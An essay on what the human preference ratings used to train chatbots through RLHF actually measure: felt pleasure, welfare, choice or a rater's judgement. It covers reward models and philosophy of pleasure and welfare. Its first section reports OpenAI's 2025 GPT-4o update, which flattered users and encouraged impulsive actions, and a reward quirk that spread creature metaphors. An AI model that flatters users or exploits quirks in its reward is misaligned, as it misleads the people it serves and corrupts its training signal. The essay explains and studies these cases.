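# What Human Preference Ratings Measure: Felt Pleasure, Welfare or Choice

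## How preference ratings are collected and what they could be measuring

A preference rating is a person's recorded judgement of an AI output: a comparison of two outputs, a score on a scale, or a thumbs up or down. Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these ratings to train language models, the programs that write the chatbots' replies, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use RLHF because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply. *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, contrasts questions that have a clear right answer with a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. A program can check a sum but not a poem, so developers show people two poems, ask which is better, and train the model on the answers.

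The training data show which reply a rater picked but not why, so it is not obvious what the choice measures. The rater may have found the reply nicer to read, thought it would do more good, or simply wanted it for herself. She may also have been applying an employer's standard, without wanting or enjoying either reply.

### From a rating to a training signal

In a paired comparison, the rater reads a request and two replies and marks the better one, often on a graded scale. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". It also describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude, which has no midpoint, so the rater must favor one reply. On a numerical scale, the rater usually scores one reply at a time from 1 to 5. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings take the least effort and come from people while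 they are using a product. ChatGPT has also shown some users two replies side by side and asked them to pick one.

Developers usually discard much of this detail before training starts by reducing each comparison to a "chosen" and a "rejected" reply. The record is the same whether the rater found the chosen reply far better or barely better. The chosen reply may also be poor, since it only had to be better than the other one.

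People cannot rate every reply that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. Its input is a request with a reply, and its output is a single number. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links that number to the comparisons. If r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B, the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that a rater prefers A:

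P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.2. Then e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^1.2 is about 3.32, so the probability that a rater picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 3.32), or about 0.69. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probability unchanged, so scores of 102.0 and 101.2 also give 0.69. The formula doesn't specify what r measures. It could be pleasure, usefulness or neat formatting, as long as the gaps match how often people pick one reply over the other.

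To fit the reward model, developers start from the ratings and work back to the scores. For each comparison they compute a penalty,

log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)),

and adjust the model to bring the total penalty down. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if she chose B. Every rating therefore pushes the chosen reply's score up relative to the rejected one's, and it pushes harder when the rating contradicts the current scores. The resulting predictions are rough. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, put the agreement between people and reward models at roughly 60 to 75 per cent in the studies they cite, which date from 2020 to 2022.

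The reward model then scores the language model's replies in place of the raters, and a training algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. A company may combine several such scores. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what OpenAI considers in its scores: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

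### Human ratings in 2026

A language model can now rank one reply above another by comparing both against a written description of good behaviour, and developers can train on its rankings. Anthropic publishes such a description, called a constitution, for its Claude models. When it released a new version in January 2026, Anthropic explained that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Claude also criticises and revises its own answers against the principles, so training does not rely on human feedback alone, as Fortune (2026) reported. For mathematics and some kinds of instruction-following, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one without needing anyone's opinion.

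It is hard to tell from outside how much human rating remains, and Lambert thinks nobody outside the laboratories knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on, but these summaries help only a little. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" without specifying whether people or models expressed the preferences. According to the same summary, chats may enter training when a user sends feedback through the thumbs buttons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists human-generated text, material that vendors and experienced professionals created, interactions from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and text from earlier GPT models. It has no entry for preference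 ratings. That is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't use them, because according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a page that tracks the documents, researchers who reviewed such summaries found them vague and incomplete. OpenAI's help pages still mention information from human trainers, alongside a growing use of synthetic data, which AI models generate.

So human ratings are one of several inputs, and outsiders do not know how much they contribute. If a model replaces the human rater, the question of what "better" means remains, but the document that the model applies now has to answer it. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". The phrase links what is good for a person to what that person decides, although people sometimes choose things that are not good for them.

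### Four things a rating could record

*Hedonic experience* is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts. Philosophers disagree about whether pleasure is a bodily feeling or an attitude. *Welfare* is what is good for a person. Theories differ on whether it consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or things such as health and friendship that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. *Choice* is what a person picks, or would pick, when her pick determines what she gets.

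A rating could also express an *evaluative judgement*, the belief that one thing is better than another. A person can hold such a belief without feeling any pleasure, and can form it on a stranger's behalf, as an examiner does when marking an essay. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick borrow a related distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, in which "what do I want?" is a question about choice and "is X better than Y?" is a question about preference. Raters are usually told to mark the better reply, which corresponds to the second question, but many will answer the first.

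The following case shows how the readings can differ. Late one evening, Ruth learns that a colleague has presented her work as his own. She writes him a furious message, copies in the whole department, and pastes the text into a chatbot before sending it. The chatbot produces two replies, one flattering and one candid. In the flattering reply, it tells her that her anger is justified, the message is brave, and a sharper last line would improve it. In the candid reply, it tells her that the message contains an accusation she cannot prove, forty people will read it, and a short private question in the morning would probably work better.

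The flattering reply almost certainly feels better to read, but the candid one is probably better for Ruth if it keeps her from a quarrel she would lose. It is harder to guess which she would choose. If she saw both, she might take the one that agrees with her, or she might take the candid one because she knows that she is angry and that this is why she asked. An annotator comparing the same two replies will choose whichever fits the instructions. Instructions that stress accuracy and care favour the candid reply. But if Ruth had asked only for help with the wording, and the instructions stressed doing what the user asked, the annotator would choose the flattering reply, since it is the only one that helps with the wording.

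With only two replies, the four readings cannot each give a different winner, but any two of them can. The table sets out three invented versions of the evening, and every pair of readings gives different winners in at least one of them.

| Version of the case | Feels better to Ruth | Better for Ruth | Ruth would choose | Annotator marks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth wants agreement; the instructions stress care | Flattering | Candid | Flattering | Candid |
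| Ruth distrusts her own temper; she asked about wording, and the instructions stress the request | Flattering | Candid | Candid | Flattering |
| Ruth distrusts her own temper; only a public protest tonight would stop the colleague from taking the credit for good; the instructions stress care | Flattering | Flattering | Candid | Candid |

If the label comes from the annotator, the record is the same in the top and bottom versions, with the candid response chosen and the flattering one rejected. That label matches what was good for Ruth only in the top version, and what she would have chosen only in the bottom version. A developer could not find out which version applied by collecting more labels of the same kind.

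Ruth's own rating is no easier to interpret. She might give the flattering reply a thumbs up because it pleased her, because she agreed with it, or because she had considered the advice and thought it sound. A hindsight rating, given a week later with the colleague's answer in front of her, could also differ from the one she gives that night, even if she is honest both times.

### Annotators and users

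Companies pay annotators to rate outputs, usually ones written for someone else's request, while users rate the replies to their own requests. An annotator does not send Ruth's message or sit in the meeting the next day. She is not angry, and she has never met the colleague. Her distance keeps flattery meant for Ruth from swaying her, but it also means she lacks most of the facts that decide which reply is better for Ruth.

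The annotator may also enjoy reading a warm, fluent reply, and that pleasure could influence her label. But she is paid to read the reply, and her pleasure in it is a poor guide to how Ruth would feel reading the same words about her own quarrel.

The way companies buy this work favours the fourth reading. Lambert describes buyers and vendors agreeing on long instructions, with corner cases and priorities, before rating begins. A smaller contract, at around half a million dollars, might deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to reject more of the early data for poor quality. Annotators therefore have a strong reason to learn what the buyer counts as good. But Lambert and colleagues say it is still an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and whether labels collected at work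 also hold for the people who use the product.

Some arrangements fall between the two roles. In Anthropic's early interface, the rater talked with the model herself and picked replies as she went, so she was rating answers to her own messages, though usually nothing in her life depended on them. Lambert also passes on a question inspired by John Schulman, a researcher who worked on ChatGPT, about whether the person who writes a request should also rate the replies. A separate rater would be harder to flatter. But separating the roles makes long conversations impractical to rate, because they need someone who can react at once, and it takes the judgement away from the one person who knows why she asked. For Ruth's case I would want both ratings, kept apart in the data, but the standard record of chosen and rejected replies has no field for which kind of rater made the choice.

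### What training does with the difference

The gap between these readings matters because developers use ratings as a training target, not only as a description of people's opinions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward model has learned a score equal to the quality of a reply plus one fifth of its flattery, because raters mostly judge quality but slightly favour praise. Adding five units of flattery then raises the score as much as adding one unit of quality. If flattery is easier for the language model to produce, training will produce it, although no rater asked for it and no developer intended it. Training can raise the score through any of the factors that Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lists as combined in a reward model's one number: honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface she used.

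OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the reward used to train a playful "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT users could select, favoured metaphors with creatures in them. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs to the same problem without those words. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to responses where nobody had selected the personality. OpenAI does not attribute this reward to human ratings, so the case shows only that training can reinforce a habit that the reward's designers did not know they were rewarding, and can spread it beyond the setting where the reward applied.

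In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, was also "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", which is close to what the flattering reply does for Ruth. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company first blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). In a longer and more cautious account, it said that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings.

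OpenAI also used ratings later, when deciding whether to release the update. It tested the update with a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

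## Pleasure as bodily feeling and pleasure as attitude

The users who tried OpenAI's April 2025 update before its release seemed to like it. Liking a reply usually involves some pleasure, but philosophers use "pleasure" for two things, only one of which is a sensation. The philosopher Fred Feldman, whose definitions Bramble quotes in *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, calls them sensory and attitudinal pleasure. Sensory pleasure is a feeling or sensation, such as the warmth of a bath. Attitudinal pleasure is the attitude a person has when she enjoys something, takes pleasure in it or delights in it, for example when she is glad that the rain has stopped.

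If Ruth is pleased when the chatbot tells her that her angry message is brave, she is pleased that someone agrees with her, not by any new taste or touch. She may also feel a warm feeling, but she could be pleased without it.

### Each kind without the other

Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, gives a simple example of attitudinal pleasure without sensory pleasure. He is pleased that the Red Sox won the World Series, but reports having no pleasant sensations as he writes.

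A sensory pleasure without the attitude is harder to find. Skidelsky's *Happiness, Pleasure and Belief* describes a dedicated monk who finds the touch of a woman's hand pleasant but takes no pleasure in it. Feldman could not accept that description. According to a review of his book *Pleasure and the Good Life*, he holds that a sensation is a sensory pleasure only because the person takes attitudinal pleasure in having it. He would have to say either that the touch does not please the monk at all, or that the monk takes pleasure in it and is also displeased with himself for doing so. The second reading is quite natural, so the story is weak evidence that sensory pleasure can occur without the attitude.

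Heathwood also separates enjoyment from being pleased that something is so. Stuart, on his way home, can be pleased that he will soon be there, but he cannot enjoy being home until he arrives, because enjoyment requires a current experience. A user can enjoy a funny reply while she reads it. The next day, she can feel nothing about it and still be pleased that she asked. If she rates the reply then, she may be reporting only that she is pleased.

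Not everyone accepts Feldman's division. Bramble finds it odd to call being pleased a pleasure, because he thinks being pleased may cause or accompany pleasure without itself being a pleasure. *Varieties of Hedonism in Feldman's Pleasure and the Good Life* (2007) raises the possibility that a pleasure can have a feel that is not purely sensory. Amusement may be an example, since finding a joke funny feels like something, but the feeling isn't located in a part of the body the way an itch is. This idea suits written replies, because what people feel as they read is seldom a taste or a touch.

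### Being pleased and judging that something is good

Attitudinal pleasure is easy to confuse with an evaluative judgement. Skidelsky distinguishes them by comparing being happy about something with taking pleasure in it. He thinks that being happy about something implies believing it is in some way good, while taking pleasure in it does not. Mary may read about the hanging of the highwayman Dick Turpin and be happy about it because the roads will be safer, without having enjoyed anything. Or she may watch the hanging and enjoy it without thinking it good. Susan can enjoy a glass of Château Lafite while believing that the bottle was a terrible waste of money.

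An annotator's rating can differ from the pleasure she feels. An annotator comparing two answers to a tax question may rate the correct one higher and feel nothing. Another may laugh at a joke in a reply but give the reply a low rating because it is wrong.

The word "pleased" can describe someone who feels no pleasure. In one of Skidelsky's examples, a man is pleased to be going out to dinner, although it will be boring, because he and his partner owe it to her parents. He prefers going to staying at home and believes they are going, but he expects no pleasure from the dinner and takes none in the prospect.

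This is a problem for accounts that define attitudinal pleasure in terms of desire and belief. Heathwood, in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, identifies pleasure with the "subjective satisfaction of desire", which means roughly that a person wants something for its own sake and believes that she has it. The dinner guest does not meet that condition, because he wants the dinner only as a way of paying a debt. But a dutiful person might want to keep her promises for its own sake, believe that she is keeping one, and take no pleasure in it. *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. If only genuine attraction counts, the account need not attribute pleasure to the dutiful promise-keeper. An annotator who wants to pick the right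 reply because her employer pays her to may also want it only in the behavioural sense.

### What makes a sensation pleasant

Most people find the pressure of a massage, the warmth of the sun, the taste of beer and the smell of fresh bread pleasant, and Heathwood asks what these have in common. On the phenomenological theory, they have something in common in how they feel. In the simplest version, which Bramble defends, they all share a single feeling of pleasure. Bramble also describes several other versions. In one, pleasant experiences resemble each other in the way that red and blue are both colours, though there is nothing bluish about red. In another, pleasantness is a dimension along which experiences vary, as sounds vary in volume.

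On the attitude theory, a sensation is pleasant because of the person's attitude toward it. Feldman takes this attitude to be attitudinal pleasure, and Heathwood takes it to be desire.

The most common argument for the attitude theory is that pleasures do not feel alike. In a passage that Bramble quotes, Feldman compares the dry, drowsy warmth of sunbathing with a cold beer on a hot day and concludes that they have almost nothing in common. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem. Smuts (2011), in *The feels good theory of pleasure*, answers that pleasures are alike in that they all feel good. Bramble replies that people describe their own experience badly, and that the feeling of pleasure may be scattered through an experience in many tiny amounts, each almost imperceptible. That would explain why Feldman cannot find it, but it also makes Bramble's view hard to check.

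Heathwood also argues from the fact that pleasantness and unpleasantness are opposites. This would be puzzling if they were just two more qualities of experience, like the sounds of middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo, which differ but aren't opposites. It makes sense if they depend on desire, because wanting a sensation and wanting not to have it are clearly opposites.

However, the attitude theory says that a sensation is pleasant because people want it, which seems backwards. People ordinarily think that they want a sensation because it is pleasant. Heathwood agrees that this can be true before the sensation begins. A man may want the beer before his first sip because he expects to find it pleasant, which on Heathwood's account means that he expects to want the taste once he has it. During the sip, though, Heathwood holds that the taste is pleasant only because the man wants it.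 He admits that this answer is less intuitive, but accepts it in order to explain what pleasures have in common.

### Heathwood's definition

Heathwood starts from the rough idea that a sensory pleasure is a sensation its subject desires, and revises it after each counterexample. In the final version, a sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given time if and only if the person who has it intrinsically desires at that time, of that very sensation, that it be occurring.

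Heathwood uses "desires" to mean that the person favours the sensation, or gives it a mental "thumbs up". Some philosophers object that nobody can want what he already has. Heathwood answers with the example of a miser whose dirty car is outside in the rain. When a neighbour suggests he would rather have it in the garage, the miser says he wants it right where it is, because the rain will wash it for free. The mental thumbs up differs from the button under a chatbot's reply. A person favours a sensation while having it, whereas a user presses the button to rate a reply, for any reason she likes and usually after reading it.

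"Intrinsically" means for its own sake. Someone who cleans a wound with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting because he takes it as a sign that the alcohol is working. Without this clause, his pain would count as a pleasure. Heathwood uses the same clause against an example from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, in which a person wants to feel pins and needles because the sensation is interesting. The person has a reason for wanting the sensation, so by Heathwood's test the desire is not intrinsic. The test depends heavily on whether people can explain their desires. Raters whose employers ask them to justify their choices will nearly always give a reason, whether or not it motivated them.

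The desire must also exist at the time of the sensation. In Heathwood's next example, a man who loved Froot Loops, a sugary cereal, as a child longs for the taste years later. He finds a box and discovers that it is far too sweet, so he no longer wants the taste once he has it. Earlier versions of the theory required a person to want the experience to continue. Heathwood and Bramble both reject that requirement because of a case from David Perry, in which someone passing a garden can enjoy the scent of the flowers without any inclination to linger.

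The words "of that very sensation" exclude a case in which a man wishes he were smelling roses without noticing that he already is. He has both the desire and the sensation but gets no pleasure. His desire is not what philosophers call *de re*, or about a particular thing, because he wants some smell of that kind rather than this one. Heathwood thinks that a person must be acquainted with a particular sensation to have a desire about it.

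Feldman had already objected to a theory much like this one. He imagined a researcher who makes himself dizzy to study dizziness and eventually comes to want the feeling for its own sake, though it may still not be pleasant. Heathwood replies that if the researcher really favours the feeling for itself, he is attracted to it, so he likes it, so he finds it pleasant. Heathwood thinks other people find this incredible only because they dislike dizziness themselves. His mother cannot bear vindaloo, but that does not show that he gets no pleasure from it. The weak point is the step from attraction to liking, since psychologists have evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately.

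### Pleasures that nobody notices

If a pleasure requires a desire about that sensation, a person cannot have pleasures she is entirely unaware of. Bramble thinks that people have them all the time. He relies partly on a case from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, in which a refrigerator whines for so long that its owner stops noticing. When the whine stops, the owner finds the silence glorious and realises that the noise had been spoiling his experience all along. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a patient who had never thought about his sense of smell until he lost it, and who then found his whole world "radically poorer".

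Heathwood (2018), in *Unconscious Pleasures and Attitudinal Theories of Pleasure*, accepts that the noise was unpleasant and the smells were pleasant, but denies that anyone was entirely unaware of them. He distinguishes a weak sense of being unaware, in which a person does not believe she is having a sensation but would notice if it stopped, from a strong sense, in which she would not notice even that. The refrigerator's owner was unaware of the noise only in the weak sense, so Heathwood argues that he could still have had an attitude to it. The noise was making the owner's experience worse, so it must have been bothering him, and being bothered by something is an attitude to it.

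Fanciullo, in *Unconscious Pleasure as Dispositional Pleasure*, agrees with Bramble that this does not work. The owner may notice a feeling of relief when the noise stops without noticing that the noise has stopped. Anyone who doubts that he had an attitude to the noise will also doubt that it was bothering him. Bramble adds that a person may be getting hundreds of faint pleasures at once, from colours, voices in the background or a breeze on the cheek, and he cannot believe that she has a separate desire about each. Some pleasures, such as being absorbed in a book, may also depend on her not attending to them. That would be a problem for a defender who says that a sensation is pleasant if she *would* want it once she noticed it.

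By contrast, Feldman (2018), in *Unconscious Pleasures and Pains*, denies, by Fanciullo's account, that there were any unnoticed pleasures or pains. On this view, the noise is not part of the owner's conscious experience while he is working. When the compressor slows down, he notices the change and dislikes what he hears, and then there is silence. He never has an unpleasant experience without knowing it. As for the smells, Feldman imagines a person whose only pleasures in life are smells she never notices. It would be odd to tell her that her life had been very good.

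Fanciullo proposes that such states are only dispositions. On this view, the owner dislikes the noise and would be annoyed whenever he thought about it, but nothing unpleasant happens in his experience while he is absorbed in his work. His relief comes from noticing that the noise he dislikes has stopped. Sacks's patient is distressed because he wants to smell things and now cannot. An advantage of this account is that it explains both cases without hidden feelings. It does not rule them out, because both men describe their earlier experience in retrospect, and their memories fit either account. *Pleasure and Desire* goes further than Bramble and counts even the signals that the gut sends to the brain about sugar and fat as unconscious pleasure.

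If Bramble is right, a rater doesn't notice part of what makes a page or a voice pleasant, so she cannot report it, although it may still affect her rating. On Feldman's view, she has no unnoticed pleasure to leave out.

### The same feelings with opposite attitudes

A different objection to the attitude theory is that it allows two people to feel exactly the same while one is delighted and the other is miserable. Pallies and Dietz, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, suppose for simplicity that the attitude is just a disposition to keep an experience going. In their example, Amy spends a wonderful day at an amusement park. Twin Amy has exactly the same conscious experience, down to the rush of the rollercoaster and the taste of the food, but she is disposed to end each experience. The attitude theory implies that Amy's day is very pleasant and Twin Amy's is miserable.

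The reverse case is harder to accept. Bob loses his job, walks home in freezing rain, breaks a toe, and cries himself to sleep after his girlfriend leaves him. Twin Bob has the same experiences, including whatever it feels like to think he is a fraud, but has the opposite attitudes. If attitudes determine whether an experience is pleasant, Twin Bob's day would have to count as extremely pleasant. Pallies and Dietz call this hedonic inversion, a phrase they take from Guy Kahane, and think it is impossible.

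A defender might say that Twin Amy could not feel the same as Amy, since someone who wants to leave will think about home while Amy thinks about the shortest queue. Pallies and Dietz answer that this makes inversion unlikely but still possible. Heathwood's vindaloo example and a similar one of Feldman's about beer suggest another reply, that people with different tastes often have the same sensation and differ only in their attitude to it. But a person who hates beer probably also feels disgust, so her whole experience differs from that of someone who likes it, even if the taste is the same.

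The defender could instead hold that attraction always comes with some feeling. Twin Amy would then lack a feeling that Amy has, so their experiences could not be identical. But then every pleasure involves a feeling of attraction, and the objection that pleasures do not feel alike applies to the attitude theory as much as to its rival. Pallies and Dietz read the philosopher Eden Lin as replying that people can detect a feeling of attraction even where they cannot detect a feeling of pleasure. Pallies and Dietz themselves find the feeling of attraction at least as hard to detect.

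Pallies and Dietz do not claim to have refuted the attitude theory. Their dilemma does not affect Heathwood's argument from opposites, which depends on the attitudes and not on whether pleasures feel alike. But the heterogeneity problem is the main reason many philosophers give for preferring the attitude theory, and they can keep that reason only if they accept that Twin Bob is having a very pleasant day.

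### Mill's comparison test

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill proposed using people's preferences to compare pleasures. He held that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling that they are morally obliged to prefer it. He wanted this test because he thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, so a little of one could be worth more than a great deal of another. But he relied on the same judges to compare amounts too, and argued that the only way to find out which of two pains is sharper is to ask people who have felt both.

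Unlike most raters, his judges have experienced both of the things they compare. An annotator has never been in Ruth's position, and Ruth usually sees only one reply.

The standard objection is that even experienced judges may prefer something for reasons other than pleasure. Someone who knows both philosophy and card games may choose philosophy because she thinks it is important, or because she wants to be the sort of person who reads it. Mill's wording excludes only preferences based on moral obligation, so it allows these other reasons. He also explained people's preference for a life that uses their higher abilities partly by a sense of dignity, which is not obviously a pleasure. If dignity moves the judges, their verdict shows which life they value more, and that life may be less pleasant.

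One reply is to ask the judges to compare the two experiences purely as pleasures, leaving out importance, consequences and self-respect. The word "intrinsically" in Heathwood's definition makes the same restriction. Restricting the comparison answers the objection in principle, but the judges have to be able to set the other reasons aside, and we can't tell from their verdict whether they did.

Mill could also have given a more ambitious answer based on his claim, which Heathwood quotes, that people desire a thing only in proportion to how pleasant they find the idea of it. If so, even the lover of philosophy is following pleasure of a kind. But the idea of a thing can be pleasant when the thing itself is not, as it was for the man with the Froot Loops. Preference would then track how attractive each option seems beforehand. That is why Mill needed judges who had experienced both options,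 though even they have to rely on memory.

### When a preference is part of the pleasure

According to the phenomenological theory, pleasure lies in how an experience feels, so a preference is evidence of pleasure and not the pleasure itself. A person can prefer the less pleasant of two experiences. Her preference is good evidence of which was more pleasant if she has had both recently and is choosing between them for how they felt. It is poor evidence if she preferred a reply because it gave the correct tax rate.

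On Heathwood's theory, wanting a sensation helps to make it a pleasure. Derek Parfit, who also explained pleasure by desire, held that a pleasure is greater the more a person wants it while it lasts. Suppose a woman hears two voices, one after the other, and wants the sound of the second more while she hears it, purely for its own sake. On this view, the second voice gives her more pleasure because she wants it more, whatever hidden feelings she might have.

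Very few preference ratings meet these conditions. A rater has usually finished reading both replies before she marks the better one, so any desire she has when she marks it is no longer about a sensation she is having. She may also have another reason for her choice, such as accuracy or her instructions. The mark is only a record of that choice, and she can make it carelessly. So even if Heathwood is right, the rating is usually just evidence of what she wanted while she was reading.

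Attitudinal pleasure fits written replies better than bodily pleasure does. If Ruth is pleased, as she reads, that the chatbot takes her side, then on Feldman's view her being pleased is the pleasure, whether or not she feels any pleasant sensation. If she sincerely says she is pleased, she is reporting that pleasure directly. A thumbs up is less clear, because she could also give one when, like the man going out to dinner, she is satisfied that the job is done but takes no pleasure in it.

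The two theories also explain disagreement between raters differently. Suppose two people hear the same recording and honestly report how much they enjoyed it, one rating it high and the other low. On the phenomenological theory, their experiences must have felt different. On a version of the attitude theory in which attraction has no feeling of its own, the recording could have felt exactly the same to both. The two ratings are consistent with either theory.

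Most of the ratings used to train the early chatbots were of text, which gives little sensory pleasure. Heathwood lists reading a good philosophy paper and hearing a funny anecdote among the "cognitive" pleasures, and Skidelsky gives mathematics as a clear case of a non-sensory pleasure. Readers mostly enjoy what a sentence means or how well it answers them, though they may also enjoy its rhythm. Heathwood's definition of sensory pleasure therefore applies to little of the pleasure people get from the written replies they rate.

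Music, images and synthetic speech are different, because the sensation is much of what the person receives. A listener can want the sound of a voice for its own sake while she is hearing it. To measure sensory pleasure, a developer could play people the same sentence in two voices and have them rate each voice as they hear it. The words would be the same, so accuracy and flattery could not explain a difference in ratings. A listener might still favour a voice because it is easier to follow or reminds her of a friend.

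## Philosophical arguments linking preference, choice and welfare

A listener who rates a voice only by how much she enjoys its sound gives fairly direct evidence of her pleasure. Whether a pleasant voice is also good for her depends on what welfare is. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families (hedonism, desire-satisfaction theories and objective-list theories), and a preference rating bears on welfare differently under each.

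### Ratings and the main theories of welfare

State hedonism holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that her states of mind are pleasant rather than unpleasant. If it is true, a rating can be evidence of welfare but never part of it, and the evidence covers a very short time. The flattering reply pleases Ruth for a minute, but a quarrel with her colleague could make her miserable for months, which would also count toward her welfare. On Feldman's attitudinal version, Ruth's pleasure as she reads is a small part of her welfare, but the thumbs up she gives afterward is not.

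The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. The machine would give a person any experiences she liked, so she could float in a tank while it seemed to her that she was writing a great novel. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, and conclude that more matters to them than how their lives feel. A hedonist can answer that they refuse because they fear the machine will break down, or because they are attached to the life they have. Philosophers thus disagree about whether preferring one life to another shows which life is better for the person.

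Desire-satisfaction theories hold that what is good for a person is getting what she wants. Their main attraction is that they never count something as good for a person if she doesn't care about it. Peter Railton, quoted by Heathwood, says that a person's good must be something she would find "in some degree compelling or attractive". Ratings look more important on these theories, because a rating can express a desire. But a desire adds to welfare only if it is satisfied, and a rating records at most the desire. Ruth mainly wants credit for her work, and wants a good reply as a means to it. If she gives the flattering reply a thumbs up because she expects it to get her the credit, and it doesn't, her rating was honest but her main desire is still frustrated.

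On objective-list theories, several things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The Happier Lives Institute, a well-being research organisation, gives knowledge, love and friendship as examples and notes that the list may also include pleasure and satisfied preferences. On such theories, a rating may be evidence of welfare without being evidence of pleasure or desire. For example, an annotator who marks a reply down for a wrong date provides some evidence about knowledge but none about whether the user liked the reply. A rating given for a friendly tone might not be evidence about anything on the list.

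The same organisation describes a fourth view, on which welfare consists in life satisfaction, a person's judgement of how her life is going overall. This is the only one of the four views on which welfare consists in a judgement. But a rater who gives a thumbs up is judging one reply, not her whole life.

### Preference as consistent choice

During the twentieth century, economists moved from defining welfare as states of mind towards defining it as the satisfaction of preferences. A. C. Pigou held the earlier view and proposed to measure welfare indirectly, through the money people would pay for what they desired. John Harsanyi held the later one, and wrote in 1977 that the ultimate test of what is good for someone can only be "his own wants and his own preferences". Preferences also had a practical advantage, because economists thought they could observe them in people's choices.

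Paul Samuelson had gone further in 1938, when he set out to describe what consumers do without mentioning any mental quantity. On the revealed-preference view that grew out of his work, preferring x to y is nothing more than choosing x when y is available, provided the choices are consistent. Write C(S) for the option that a person picks from a set S. The consistency condition, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference, is this:

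If C(S) = x and y is in S, then C(T) is never y for any set T that contains x.

Suppose a chatbot offers Ruth a candid reply, a flattering one and an evasive one. She picks the candid reply whenever it is available, and the flattering one when the only alternative is evasive. Her choices meet the condition, and the ranking candid, flattering, evasive explains them all. She would break the condition if she picked the candid reply over the flattering one in a pair but chose the flattering one from all three. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1959 that when a person's choices from every finite set of options meet the condition, a single ranking explains them all. An economist can then assign the options numbers, such as 3, 2 and 1, and call them utilities. These numbers show only the order of the options and don't measure a feeling, so 300, 2 and 1 would work just as well.

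An annotator's labels fit this view badly. She will receive neither reply, so she is not choosing which one to receive. She chooses whether to mark A or B, and either mark brings her pay or a complaint from the buyer. Strictly, her labels reveal a preference between two ways of doing her job. A user who sees two replies side by side and continues with one of them comes closer to choosing between the replies themselves.

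Consistent choice also implies nothing about welfare without a further assumption. In a 1971 textbook that Heathwood quotes, the economist D. M. Winch made this assumption explicit by stipulating that a person is "better off if he is in a chosen position". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds a similar dependence in AI training. Developers replace values with preferences, and training on preferences should produce a system that shares human values if the assumptions of economic theory are correct.

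### Commitment, false belief and Hausman's alternative

The economist Amartya Sen attacked that assumption in *Rational Fools* (1977) by distinguishing two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, you act from sympathy when you try to stop it, and you feel better if you succeed. If it does not make you worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to act, you act from commitment. A person acting from commitment can knowingly choose the option that is worse for her.

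In Sen's example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. This reply would be fair if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed his friend's pleasure in the large one. But the first boy is angry, which suggests that he would have chosen the small apple out of politeness while wanting the large one. He would have made the same choice from either motive, but the small apple would have been the better outcome for him only if he was acting from sympathy.

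Annotators may often be in the polite boy's position. An annotator who finds a cautious reply tedious but rates it higher because she has agreed to apply the buyer's standard is choosing from commitment. If she does so only to keep her job, she is serving her own interest, but that interest is in the job, not the reply.

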